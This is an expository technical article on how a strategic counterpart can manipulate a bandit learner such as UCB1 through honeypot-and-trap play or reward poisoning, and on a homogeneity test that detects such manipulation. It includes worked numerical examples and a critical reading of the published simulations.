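# Detecting when a strategic counterpart has manipulated a learner's rewards

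## When another player determines the rewards a learner learns from

Many computer programs learn by trying the available actions, recording the reward from each, and favouring those that have given the best rewards. The simplest version of this task is the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines and can find out which one pays best only by playing them. A slot machine pays in the same way whatever the gambler concludes. In other cases, the rewards come from another player, who gains or loses by what the learner comes to prefer and may choose its moves with that in mind. This player could be a seller who sets prices for an automated buyer, or an employer who sets the terms of pay for a worker still finding out which tasks are worth the effort.

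The other player can make one action yield high rewards, wait until the learner has settled on it, and then change its own play to exploit the learner's habit. The detection problem is whether the learner or its designer can notice this from the record of rewards, when every reward may be genuine and every move by the other player may be within the rules.

### The game and its benchmark

Researchers model this situation as a repeated game between a leader (called the optimizer or the principal in some papers) and a learning follower. The leader's moves determine the rewards for the follower's actions. The follower does not know the payoffs in advance and chooses actions based on the rewards it has received. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş, 2026) uses a very small example. In each cell, the leader's payoff comes first and the follower's second. The action names are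 only labels.

| | Follower: Left | Follower: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: Top | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Leader: Bottom | 1, 0.45 | 0, 0.55 |

The leader wants to play Bottom and have the follower play Left. But a follower who knew the leader would play Bottom would choose Right, for a reward of 0.55 instead of 0.45, and the leader would get nothing. The classical way to give the follower a reason to play Left is to commit to a mixed strategy (a fixed set of probabilities over the leader's own actions). The leader announces this strategy, and the follower picks its best response. If the leader plays Top with probability p, the follower's average reward is p + 0.45(1 − p) for Left and 0.55(1 − p) for Right, so Left is at least as good when p is at least 1/11. The leader's average reward per round when the follower plays Left is 1 − p, so it chooses p = 1/11 and gets 10/11, or about 0.91 (calculated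 from the table).

That figure is the game's Stackelberg value, the most a leader can earn per round by announcing a fixed mixed strategy to a follower who best-responds. In symbols, with x for the leader's mixture, j for a follower action, and U_L and U_F for the average payoffs of leader and follower,

$$V=\max_{x}\ \max_{j\in BR(x)} U_L(x,j),\qquad BR(x)=\arg\max_{j} U_F(x,j).$$

The formula breaks ties in the leader's favour, which matters in the example because at p = 1/11 both actions give the follower a payoff of exactly 0.5. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) caution that this convention is part of the benchmark and that a given learning algorithm may not break ties this way. To make a real learner prefer the action the leader wants, the leader would have to play Top slightly more than one time in eleven.

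The game now runs for T rounds without any announcement. In the model of Kocabay and colleagues, the leader picks a mixture each round, the follower picks an action, and the follower receives its average payoff against that mixture plus mean-zero noise. The follower sees only its own action and this noisy payoff, not the leader's move or what the other action would have yielded. Other models give the learner more information. For example, the learner that Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis study sees what every action would have yielded. This difference matters for detection because a test can only use what somebody has observed.

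Repetition also lets the leader influence the follower's later choices through earlier rewards. In a one-shot game, the follower's choice depends on the leader's current mixed strategy, but in the repeated game it depends on the whole reward history, which the leader has helped determine.

### UCB1 and what it takes for granted

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proposed the learning rule that will matter most here, UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"). The follower tries each action once. After that it computes an index for every action j and plays the one with the highest:

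$$\bar r_j+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_j}}$$

Here r̄_j is the average reward that action j has paid so far, n_j is the number of times the follower has played it, and n is the number of rounds so far. An action can have a high index for two reasons, as the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) explains: it has paid well, or the follower has hardly tried it. Suppose that after 100 rounds the follower has played Left 90 times and Right 10 times. The bonuses work out at about 0.32 and 0.96, so the follower goes back to Right unless Left's average is ahead by more than 0.64. (Kocabay and colleagues replace the 2 by an adjustable constant: their bonus is c√(ln n / n_j), which is the original rule when c is √2.)

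The rule comes with a strong guarantee. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an action's true average falls short of the best action's by Δ, then in n rounds the follower plays that action, in expectation, at most

$$\frac{8\ln n}{\Delta^2}+1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}$$

times. Take a leader who plays Top and Bottom with equal probability for ever. Left then pays 0.725 on average and Right 0.275, and the bound allows at most about 368 plays of Right in the first 10,000 rounds (again a calculation). Against a steady leader, then, UCB1 finds the best response without ever seeing the payoff table.

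The proof uses a standard inequality about averages. Once the follower has played an action s times, the chance that the action's average reward is more than √(2 ln t / s) above its true mean is at most 1/t⁴, and the same bound applies to the chance that it is that far below. So the index of the best action is almost never lower than that action's true mean. This argument assumes that each action has a true mean. The theorem assumes that each action's rewards are independent draws from one fixed distribution, though Auer and colleagues remark that a weaker condition is enough, namely that the expected value of an action's next reward is always the same number, regardless of its past rewards.

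A leader violates this condition by playing Top until the follower has settled on Left, then switching to Bottom. The switch lowers the expected reward of Left from 1 to 0.45. The average in the follower's index then mixes rewards from before and after the switch, and the bonus added to it measures uncertainty about a single fixed expected reward, which Left no longer has.

Some bandit algorithms, such as those in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002), make no statistical assumptions about the rewards. They therefore don't rely on a false premise about how rewards are generated, but a learner using them may still be open to manipulation. Guarantees for such algorithms usually concern regret, the gap between what the learner earned and what the best single action would have earned on the same sequence of payoffs. A "no-regret" learner is one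 whose regret per round shrinks to zero. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis point out that we can infer little from such a guarantee about a leader who chose the sequence strategically.

### Altered rewards and genuine ones

Much of the security research on bandit learners concerns reward poisoning, a related threat in which an outsider alters the learner's rewards. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, describe the attacker as a "man in the middle" who can add to or subtract from the reward the environment generates before the learner sees it. The attacker can succeed simply by replacing the reward with zero whenever the learner picks anything but the target action. Against any learner with the usual logarithmic regret, the attacker needs to do this only on the order of log T times in T rounds, and Rangi and colleagues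 prove that an attack on UCB cannot succeed with a lower order of changes. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, measure an attack by the total change it makes to the rewards. They show that, in some environments within a standard class of sequential decision problems, an attacker must make a total change proportional to the length of the interaction, even when the learner has no defence.

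A monitor that can check rewards at the source can look for poisoning by comparing the reward the environment produced with the one the learner received. These checks take resources, but Rangi and colleagues show that a learner can recover its normal performance with a number of checks that again grows only like log T, however much the attacker alters the rewards.

When a leader manipulates a learner through legal play, there is no separate true reward to compare with the observed one. If Left gives a reward of 1, the leader really played Top, and an audit would find every reward in the history correct. But the payoff table limits what the leader can do. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. A peer chooses a or b. The victim chooses a, b or "no-op", and receives 1 for matching the peer, r for no-op (with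 r between 0 and 1), and 0 otherwise. An attacker who controls the peer wants no-op to be the victim's best choice by a margin ε. However the peer mixes its actions, it plays one of them at least half the time, so matching that action gives an average reward of at least 0.5. The attack can therefore work only if r is at least 0.5 + ε and the peer randomises. A poisoner, who can change rewards directly, would raise r to 1 + ε.

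The remaining evidence for a monitor is mostly change over time, where the same action yields different rewards in different stretches of the game, or a mismatch between the rewards and something the leader promised. Even this evidence is incomplete, because the follower learns only about the actions it plays. After the switch to Bottom, Right yields 0.10 more than Left, but the follower can't see this in its reward history until it tries Right again. UCB1's bonus forces only a few such tries. For a version of the rule with a larger bonus, Rangi and colleagues prove that once t is large enough, the follower has played every action at least ln(t/2) times by round t, regardless of the rewards it has received. With two actions and 100,000 rounds, that guarantees about 11 plays of each action.

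### What counts as manipulation

If every move is legal, a definition of manipulation cannot rest on broken rules. One natural idea is that the leader picks its moves for their effect on what the follower will do later, and profits from that effect. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, turn this into something measurable by fixing the honest alternative first. Play is non-deceptive when it follows a fixed, publicly known mixed strategy. The best a leader can do under that restriction is the Stackelberg value V in every round. The deception bonus is whatever the best possible sequence of moves would earn on top:

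$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}U_L(a_t,b_t)\;-\;T\,V$$

where b_t is the follower's response in round t to the leader's earlier moves.

One of their examples shows how large the bonus can get. The follower sees the leader's past moves and plays whatever would have done best against them. Leader and follower each choose a or b. The follower wins 1 from the leader if they match and loses 1 to it if they differ. The follower also has a third option, which pays it a tiny positive amount and gives the leader nothing. A leader committed to a fixed strategy can do no better than play a and b with equal probability, in which case the follower takes the third option and the leader earns 0. Suppose instead that the leader alternates b, a, b, a. When the counts are level, the follower takes the third option. When b is one ahead, the follower plays b, the leader plays a, and the leader wins 1.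 The leader wins about every second round, so counting the rounds gives a bonus of at least T/2. Over any even number of rounds, the leader plays each action exactly half the time, as the honest mixture would on average, so only the order of its moves reveals the manipulation.

Other games have no bonus. If one of the follower's actions is best whatever the leader does, no sequence of moves by the leader will make this follower choose a different one.

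Some earlier work treats a bluff in poker as deception, but Ahmadi and colleagues class randomising as mere unpredictability, because the follower can know the odds and respond to them. Their standard example of deception is the pool shark, who plays badly until somebody bets money. But the bonus also includes the gain from any other change of play that benefits the leader, whether or not the leader planned it or the follower lost by it. A leader who is still learning the game and improves halfway through would count. That seems too broad for an accusation of deception, though it is workable as a measure.

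A leader with a fixed mixture gives each follower action a constant expected reward, which is the condition under which UCB1's guarantee holds. Testing whether an action's rewards are stable is therefore a reasonable stand-in for testing whether the leader is playing honestly, meaning with a fixed mixture. Calculating how much a leader could gain through manipulation is harder. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that even approximating the leader's best payoff against the follower in their example is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove a related result for a broad class of no-regret learners. However, a leader can still gain without finding the best sequence. In the honeypot and trap, for example, it first gives high rewards for one action and then exploits the follower's learned preference for that action.

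The roles can also be reversed, with the follower manipulating a leader who is learning. Yu and Chen (2024) give an example in *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games*. The follower knows the leader's payoffs and deliberately responds badly to the leader's better action until the leader settles on the other one. The follower then earns 1 per round instead of 0.1.

### Alarms, misses and delays

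A monitor that checks a reward history for changes can raise an alarm when nothing has changed (a false alarm) or fail to raise one after a change (a missed detection). The detection delay is the number of rounds between a change and the alarm that detects it. In a game of fixed length, a change that the monitor would detect only after the last round counts as a missed detection.

The statistical literature on change detection treats false alarms and slow detection as a tradeoff. The review *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) states the goal as detecting a change as quickly as possible subject to a limit on false alarms. Most detectors accumulate evidence and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Lowering the threshold shortens the delay but produces more false alarms. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) adds that when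 an undetected attack does damage, choosing the threshold partly means choosing how much damage to accept.

The smaller the change is relative to the noise, the longer the delay has to be. In the review's example, the mean moves from 0 to 0.1 while individual observations have a standard deviation of 1. By calculation, it takes about 400 observations after the change before their average is two standard errors away from the old mean. In the noise-free version of the game above, the learner can see the fall from 1 to 0.45 on the first round.

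In *Online Heavy-tailed Change-point detection* (2023), the formal guarantee on worst-case detection delay depends on the size of the change, when it occurs, and the tolerated probability of failure. The paper defines this delay only for histories with exactly one change, because with several changes a detector may catch some and miss others, making "the" delay ambiguous. The definition therefore doesn't cover a leader that changes its play more than once.

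The learner also cannot tell from the rewards alone why they changed. A leader who starts to play Bottom only because its circumstances shifted produces the same rewards as one who planned the switch from the first round. An alarm raised at the switch would correctly indicate a change in the rewards, but the leader might not have manipulated them.

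## How a leader lures a UCB1 follower, with numbers

Kocabay and colleagues generalize the switch from Top to Bottom described above into a strategy and work out when it benefits the leader. The leader picks a target action for the follower to keep playing. During the honeypot, the leader plays a mixture that gives the follower high rewards for the target and low rewards for the alternatives. During the trap that follows, the leader plays the mixture it prefers. Another action would now give the follower a higher reward, but the follower stays with the target for a while because its average still includes the honeypot rewards.

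The leader needs to know a lot to do this. In the main version of the model, it knows both players' payoffs, the follower's learning rule, and the constant c in the exploration bonus. It also sees how often the follower has played each action and the average reward from each, so it can calculate the follower's indices and predict the next choice.

### How long the follower stays, and when that pays

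Suppose the trap begins after τ rounds. By then the follower has played the target N times and received a total reward of M from it. During the trap the target pays ρ on average. If the follower has played the target in each of the first q rounds of the trap, it plays it again when

$$\frac{M+q\rho}{N+q}+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\tau+q+1)}{N+q}}\;>\;\max_{j\neq \text{target}}\left[\bar r_j+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\tau+q+1)}{N_j}}\right].$$

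The left side is the target's index, which falls towards ρ as trap rewards dilute the honeypot rewards. The right side is the highest index among the other actions. The follower isn't playing them, so their averages and counts stay fixed and only the logarithm grows. The lock-in duration Δ is the number of rounds before the right side reaches the left.

The honeypot has to last at least until the target's index is strictly the highest. A longer honeypot produces a longer lock-in, but the leader gives up payoff while it lasts. Kocabay and colleagues cap the honeypot at a constant times √(T ln T) rounds. Since the leader's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, it loses at most that much in total during the honeypot. For T = 200,000, √(T ln T) is about 1,560.

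Write H for the least the leader earns per round during the honeypot, L for what it earns per round in the trap, and V for the Stackelberg value. Suppose that the leader goes back to its Stackelberg mixture once the follower has escaped, and earns V in every round after that. Its total payoff G then satisfies

$$G-TV\;\ge\;\Delta\,(L-V)-\tau\,(V-H).$$

So manipulation beats the best fixed commitment whenever Δ(L − V) is greater than τ(V − H). If the lock-in also grows in proportion to T while the honeypot grows only like √(T ln T), the leader's advantage grows in proportion to T. The paper's own example shows that these growth rates can't be taken for granted.

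### The two indices in the small game

This example uses the two-by-two game from the previous section, with Left as the target, Top as the honeypot and Bottom as the trap. The follower's reward for Left is therefore 1 in the honeypot and 0.45 in the trap. Kocabay and colleagues set c to 0.2 and continue the honeypot until the follower has played Left 1,000 times.

The follower tries Right once at the start, while the leader is playing Top, and gets 0. It has no reason to try Right again during the honeypot, so at the switch Right's average is 0 and its index consists entirely of the bonus, 0.2√(ln n). These are the two indices as the trap goes on, calculated from the published settings:

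| Round | Left's average | Left's index | Right's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,002 (switch) | 1.000 | 1.017 | 0.526 |
| 2,000 | 0.725 | 0.738 | 0.551 |
| 3,000 | 0.633 | 0.644 | 0.566 |
| 4,528 | 0.572 | 0.580 | 0.580 |

The indices meet at about 0.580, within a few rounds of round 4,528, when Kocabay and colleagues report that the follower escapes. The lock-in therefore lasts about 3,526 rounds. Once the follower tries Right, it gets 0.55, which raises Right's index further, so it keeps playing Right for some time.

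The small value of c matters a lot. In the original UCB1, c is √2, about seven times as large. By calculation, a follower using that value would have tried Right about 12 times during the honeypot and gone back to it within about 70 rounds of the switch.

The lock-in also depends on a single observation, the follower's one try of Right, which gives exactly 0 because all the reported experiments use noise-free rewards. If noise had raised that reward to 0.1, the follower would have gone back to Right around round 2,730, and the lock-in would have been half as long (again a calculation). Kocabay and colleagues prove a version of the lock-in result for noisy rewards that holds with high probability. In that version, the leader has to allow for sampling error in every average, so the target needs a larger lead at the switch.

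A leader who is slightly wrong about c can still succeed. The paper gives a bound on the error within which the target is still ahead at the switch. In this game the bound is about 0.18, so the follower would still choose Left at the switch even if its c were 0.38 rather than 0.2.

### What the simulations found

The results below are for followers with no defence. In each case, the comparison leader plays its Stackelberg mixture from the start against the same kind of follower.

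| Game | c | Deceptive leader | Stackelberg leader | Difference | Lock-in, in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game | 2.0 | 2,107 | 9,897 | −7,789 | 2 |
| Security game | 2.0 | 3,058 | 3,048 | +10 | 2 |
| Two-by-two game, leader stays in the trap | 0.2 | 4,950 | 95,009 | −90,059 | 3,526 |
| Two-by-two game, leader returns to the Stackelberg mixture | 0.2 | 150,188 | 95,009 | +55,179 | 3,526 |

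In the matrix and security games, the follower explores much more and escapes two rounds after the switch. The deceptive leader ends up with about a fifth of the comparison leader's payoff in the matrix game, while in the security game its payoff is 0.3% higher. If payoffs in the security game lie between 0 and 1, as in the theory, a two-round trap can't produce a gain of 10, so most of the gain must have another source.

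The loss in the matrix game doesn't contradict the theorem. Kocabay and colleagues point out that a negative average result means either that one of the theorem's conditions failed or that the simulated comparison leader differs from the one in the theory. The lock-in of two rounds makes it fairly clear which condition failed.

The third row shows the result when the leader never leaves the trap. The follower played Left in 2.975% of the 200,000 rounds, or 5,950 times. The first 1,000 plays were in the honeypot and earned the leader nothing, while the other 4,950 earned it 1 each. After the escape, the follower occasionally returns to Left, but each visit gives it 0.45 and slightly lowers Left's average. By the last round, both indices have settled at about 0.55, which is Right's true reward. UCB1 therefore recovers from the honeypot, and a leader that keeps exploiting it after that earns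 almost nothing.

### Where the gain of 55,179 comes from

In the last row, the deceptive leader earns 150,188, which is 58% more than the Stackelberg leader. Both fall well short of the game's Stackelberg value, which is 10/11 per round, or about 181,818 over 200,000 rounds. The gain is therefore not a clear success for deception, since it exists only because the Stackelberg leader did even worse.

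The reason is the tie between Left and Right discussed in the previous section. The Stackelberg value assumes that the follower picks Left, but UCB1 splits its plays about equally between the two. The comparison leader's payoff is what it would earn if the follower played Left in about 52% of rounds.

An honest leader could fix this by playing Top slightly more often, 11% of the time instead of about 9.1%. Left then gives the follower 0.5105 and Right gives 0.4895. Setting the two indices equal at the last round suggests that the follower would play Right only about 960 times and the leader would earn about 177,000, some 27,000 more than the deceptive leader earned. Nobody has reported running this simulation, but the estimate is simple enough to trust as a rough figure.

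The profit condition fails here too. The leader earns 1/11 more than V per round during the trap's 3,526 rounds, a gain of about 321, but 10/11 less than V per round during the honeypot's 1,002 rounds, a loss of about 911. Kocabay and colleagues' procedure for certifying that a game is open to manipulation ends by checking this condition. They call the two-by-two game a certified instance, but it fails the check with a 1,000-round honeypot.

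The deceptive leader earned about 3,526 from the trap and nearly all its payoff, about 146,700, after the follower had escaped and the leader had returned to its Stackelberg mixture. Over those 195,000 rounds it earned about 0.75 per round, less than the V of about 0.91 that the theorem requires.

Left and Right both give the follower a reward of 0.5 in this last phase, so its preference depends on its history. Left gave 1,000 rewards that were 0.5 above this level during the honeypot and 3,526 that were 0.05 below it during the trap, for a net surplus of about 324. Averaged over all the follower's plays of Left by the end, this surplus raises Left's average reward by only 0.002. Because the two actions were otherwise tied, that was enough to make the follower choose Left in 83% of all rounds. The honeypot's lasting effect was therefore to break a tie, and the leader gave up a lot of reward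 to achieve it. The honest leader in the calculation above breaks the tie better by playing Top slightly more often.

A shorter honeypot would meet the condition. With 20 plays of Left before the switch, the same index calculation gives a lock-in of about 450 rounds. The leader gains about 41 points more during the lock-in than it would have at V per round, and loses about 20 during the honeypot. Manipulation can therefore beat the honest ceiling in this game by roughly 20 points out of 181,818, not counting whatever the leader loses bringing the follower back to Left afterwards. If the honeypot is longer than about 70 rounds, the leader loses more during it than it gains from the lock-in.

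A longer game doesn't help a leader who springs the trap only once. Right's bonus passes 0.45 at around round 158 and keeps growing, while Left's average in the trap sinks towards 0.45, so the follower must eventually leave Left. The lock-in is about 3.5 times as long as the honeypot in the published run, and this ratio shrinks as the honeypot gets longer. The leader can't get a lock-in proportional to T from a honeypot of order √(T ln T) here.

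This leaves the mechanism in reasonable shape and the evidence for its profitability in poor shape. The lock-in result is correct and easy to check by hand. But the simulations contain no example in which a UCB1 follower's leader beats the Stackelberg value. They also cover only a handful of games. (The paper also tests the strategy against a follower with a change-point test and against one that uses the randomised rule EXP3. It averages the EXP3 results over just five random seeds.)

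### How much deception pays in other games

Deception can gain a leader much more against other learners. Ahmadi and colleagues measured the deception bonus against the follower in their earlier example, which best-responds to the leader's past moves. They ran 500 trials for each setting, drawing every payoff at random between −1 and 1. They varied the number of actions in games of 25 rounds, and the number of rounds in games with three actions.

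The average bonus was much larger in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, than in games with unrelated payoffs, where it was consistently low. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that unrelated payoffs often leave room for an outcome that suits both players, so there is less to gain by misleading the other side. The bonus rose with the number of actions in zero-sum games but changed little in the others. In both kinds of game, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

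These averages don't carry over directly to UCB1. Ahmadi and colleagues' follower never explores or randomises, which makes it unusually easy to predict. It also has more information than a UCB1 follower, because it observes the reward every action would have given. Still, the results suggest that a designer has more reason to worry when the learner faces a direct competitor than when it faces a counterpart with partly shared interests.

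Against learners with a no-regret guarantee, the possible gain in a zero-sum game is smaller. *On the Exploitability of FTRL Dynamics* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies a large family of these learners, called follow-the-regularized-leader. Such a learner adds up what each of its actions would have earned so far and shifts its probabilities towards the best ones. A step size η sets the speed of this shift, and a penalty term keeps the learner from putting all its probability on one action too soon. In T rounds, a leader who knows the game and the learner's rule can earn at least TV, and at most TV plus the learner's regret. Since a no-regret learner's regret per round shrinks to zero, the leader's gain above V per round must also shrink to zero.

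Within that limit, even a leader that never changes its strategy gains a surplus while the learner is working out which actions are bad. This surplus is proportional to the number of bad actions divided by η. When there are no bad actions to eliminate, the leader has to vary its play to gain a surplus. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis construct an alternating strategy that keeps the learner moving back and forth between different best responses. They prove that in random zero-sum games it earns a surplus of at least order ηT with high probability, or at least order √T with the common choice of η proportional to 1/√T. The strategy does not depend on which penalty term the learner uses.

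The paper compares this strategy to traps in earlier work on auctions and contracts. One result from that work, outside zero-sum games, is much more drastic: a seller extracts nearly the whole surplus from a buyer who uses a no-regret rule. The cap on the leader's profit therefore depends on the game being zero-sum, since a no-regret guarantee alone doesn't provide it.

### How hard it is to find the best deception

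The NP-hardness result of Ahmadi and colleagues applies to getting within any constant factor of the best possible payoff against their follower, and to getting within T^α of that payoff for any fixed α between 0 and 1. It holds even in zero-sum games.

The proof for the constant factor encodes a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, as a game. The puzzle asks whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that every clause holds, where each clause contains three variables or their negations. The leader has a "true" action and a "false" action for each variable, plus one action called Done. Ahmadi and colleagues choose the payoffs so that the follower will play Done in the last round only if the leader has set every variable exactly once and satisfied every clause. If the leader also plays Done in that round, it collects a payoff so large that any near-optimal plan must include it. A fast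 method for planning deception would therefore also solve 3-SAT.

In another of their games, the leader has five actions, and only one combination of moves gives it any payoff. To get the follower to play its part of that combination, the leader first has to balance its earlier moves so that several of the follower's running totals cancel out exactly. With the payoffs in their example, this takes at least 12,901 rounds. No short repeating pattern of moves gets the leader close to the best payoff.

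NP-hardness doesn't protect a learner in a small game, because it concerns the worst case as the number of actions grows. When the leader has only a few actions, Ahmadi and colleagues give an exact method that builds the leader's best plan round by round, tracking only how many times the leader has used each action. The method works for any follower whose behaviour depends only on those counts. With two leader actions, the number of steps grows like T², which is manageable for games of moderate length.

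The leader may not need to know the follower's exact rule either. Ahmadi and colleagues consider a leader who knows only that the follower uses one of a finite list of rules, each based on how often the leader played each action in the last m rounds. The leader prepares a lure for each rule and treats choosing between the lures as a bandit problem. It can get at least half of the best possible payoff, minus a loss that grows like √T when m and the list are fixed. The method requires the leader to have an action that gives both players zero whatever the follower does, which it can repeat to clear the follower's memory between attempts. No comparable result covers UCB1, whose memory goes back to the first round.

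## The case for testing whether an action's rewards are consistent

In the honeypot example, UCB1 averages Left's 1,000 rewards of 1 together with the later rewards of 0.45. A learner could also test whether one unchanging source could plausibly have produced both. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024) use this kind of test as a defence in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, though they study reward poisoning rather than legal play. They argue that most known poisoning attacks change rewards so heavily that the attack can be detected from the record of rewards. If so, a designer could keep an ordinary learner such as UCB1 and add a test.

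The alternative to testing is a learning rule that tolerates corrupted rewards, but such rules can increase regret even when nobody interferes. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) proves regret bounds for several of them. If the learner knows a limit C on the total change an attacker can make, its regret grows like log T plus a term proportional to C. If it doesn't know the limit, the bounds grow at least like √T, even when C is very small. A test doesn't change UCB1's choices until it raises an alarm, so it adds no regret before then.

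### The test, step by step

The test assumes that, in an honest environment, each action's rewards have a fixed mean and σ-sub-Gaussian noise. This means that large deviations are no more likely than a standard bound for normal noise with standard deviation σ allows. The learner first picks δ, the probability of a false alarm that it is willing to accept. For an action it has played n times, out of N available actions, it computes the radius

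$$\beta(n,\delta)=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,\ln\frac{\pi^2 N n^2}{3\delta}}.$$

After every round, the learner draws an interval around each action's average reward so far, extending by this radius on either side. It raises an alarm as soon as the intervals for any one action no longer all share a point. To check this, it needs to store only two numbers per action, the highest lower end and the lowest upper end so far.

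In the settings that Wang and colleagues simulate (ten actions, σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05), the radius is 0.36 after one play, 0.15 after ten and 0.06 after a hundred. If an action's first reward is 0.9, its first interval runs from 0.54 to 1.26. A second reward of 0.3 would bring the average to 0.6, and the new interval, from 0.32 to 0.88, would overlap the first. A second reward of −0.5 would instead bring the average to 0.2. The new interval would then end at 0.48, entirely below the first, and the learner would raise an alarm.

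If all the intervals share a point, the action's true mean could have stayed at that value throughout. The test raises an alarm when no such value exists. Statisticians call this kind of check a test of homogeneity, and Wang and colleagues trace theirs to a 1982 paper by Buishand on rainfall records.

### Why false alarms stay below δ

For an action with a fixed mean, the chance that the average of n rewards misses the mean by β or more is at most 2exp(−nβ²/2σ²). With the radius above, this comes to

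$$\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 N n^2}.$$

Summing this over all n ≥ 1 gives δ/N, because the sum of 1/n² is π²/6. Summing over the N actions then gives δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval the learner draws contains the true mean of its action. Each action's intervals then have that mean in common, so the learner never raises an alarm. Since the bound covers all rounds at once, the learner can check after every round without raising the overall risk of a false alarm.

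The argument depends on the mean staying fixed. Intersecting all the confidence intervals so far gives a tighter estimate of a fixed quantity, but the intersection can become empty if the quantity moves. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) discusses this as a nuisance for people running experiments. Wang and colleagues use an empty intersection as their alarm.

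The bound also applies to legal play, so a leader who keeps to a fixed mixture sets off the alarm with probability at most δ. But the designer has to supply σ. The guarantee fails if σ is too small, while a value that is too large widens the intervals, so the test misses more manipulation.

### What an undetected attacker can achieve against UCB1

The attacker in the paper wants the learner to play a target action in nearly every round, while keeping the total change to the rewards small compared with T. The usual method is to lower the rewards of all the other actions. Wang and colleagues prove that an attacker who avoids setting off an alarm will mostly fail if the first action the learner tries gives a high enough reward.

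Let r₁ be that first reward and μ the true mean of the target action. The condition is that r₁ exceeds μ by more than β(1), or about 0.36 in the settings above. Write g for the excess, r₁ − μ − β(1), and C for the total change the attacker makes. If the learner has raised no alarm by round T, then with probability at least 1 − 1/T³ it has played the target at most

$$\max\left\{\frac{3C}{g},\ \frac{81\sigma^2\ln T}{g^2},\ \left(\frac{\pi^2N}{3\delta}\right)^{2/5}\right\}$$

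times. For example, if r₁ is 0.72 above μ, an undetected attacker who changes the rewards by a total of 10 gets at most about 83 plays of the target in 10,000 rounds.

The proof combines the test with UCB1's exploration bonus. If the test raises no alarm, every later interval for the first action must overlap that action's initial interval, so its average after n plays is at least r₁ − β(1) − β(n). The paper's version of UCB1 adds a bonus of 3σ√(ln t / n), which is larger than β(n) from about round 14 in these settings. From then on, the first action's index stays above r₁ − β(1), which is above μ. As the learner keeps playing the target, the target's index falls towards μ unless the attacker uses part of C to raise the target's rewards. Once the target's index falls below the first action's, the learner plays something else.

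An attack that works reliably is therefore likely to set off the alarm. Suppose the first action's true mean exceeds the target's by a little more than 0.61, which is β(1) plus an allowance for noise in the first reward. In a long enough game, the learner then detects any such attack with a probability of at least about 95% minus the attack's chance of failing. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result, with the same threshold, for ε-greedy, which usually plays the action with the best average so far and sometimes picks one at random.

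### What the simulations found

Wang and colleagues simulated problems with 10 actions over 10,000 rounds and with 30 actions over 20,000 rounds, running each experiment 20 times. They drew the actions' mean rewards from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and added normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each reward. The attacker used a well-known 2018 method by Jun and colleagues. Across ten environments, the first action's mean exceeded the target action's by β(1)/8 to 64β(1), or roughly 0.05 to 23.

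The learner detected this attack with high probability, and the number of actions and rounds made almost no difference. The paper shows these results in graphs, without exact rates. With UCB1, the alarm usually came soon after the learner had tried every action once, because the attack lowers rewards sharply from the start. With ε-greedy, the alarms came at more scattered times. The ε-greedy learner chose entirely at random for the first 5,000 rounds with 10 actions and the first 15,000 with 30, an unusually long period of exploration.

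A further experiment tested the threshold directly, using an attack that Wang and colleagues designed to avoid the alarm. When r₁ exceeded μ by 0.8β(1), which is 0.29 in these settings, the learner played the target in a number of rounds that grew in proportion to T, but the attack failed when the excess was 1.2β(1), or 0.43. The theory therefore predicts the outcome quite sharply.

The experiments still favor the test because the noise is small compared with the differences between actions. If the means come from the same distribution and the attacker's target is a random action other than the best, the first reward can be calculated to cross the threshold in about 44% of ten-action environments. With σ = 1 instead of 0.1, β(1) would be 3.6 and the share would fall to about 2%.

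All the reported runs also include an attack, so only the proof supports the false alarm rate. Wang and colleagues mention that the learner could restart its estimates after an alarm, but they don't otherwise specify what it should do. The graphs stop counting plays of the target when the alarm goes off, so they don't show what the learner earns afterwards. Wang and colleagues say that the test can easily protect most existing algorithms, but they demonstrate only detection.

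### When a hidden attack succeeds

Wang and colleagues prove that if r₁ is less than μ + β(1), an attacker can succeed without being more likely to cause an alarm than an honest environment would be. The learner then plays the target in all but about log T rounds, and the total change to the rewards also grows like log T. In the ten-action setting, with r₁ above μ by half of β(1), the bound implies that the learner plays other actions in at most about 60 of 10,000 rounds, with a probability of about 95%. An attack on ε-greedy is also possible below the threshold, but the total change it requires rises much faster as r₁ approaches the threshold.

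The paper describes the first reward as outside anyone's control. The guarantee depends heavily on this assumption because it covers the reward the learner observes, which an attacker could also have altered. More generally, a test for inconsistency can't detect an alteration that has been the same size since an action's first reward, because an unmanipulated environment with a different mean would produce exactly the same record.

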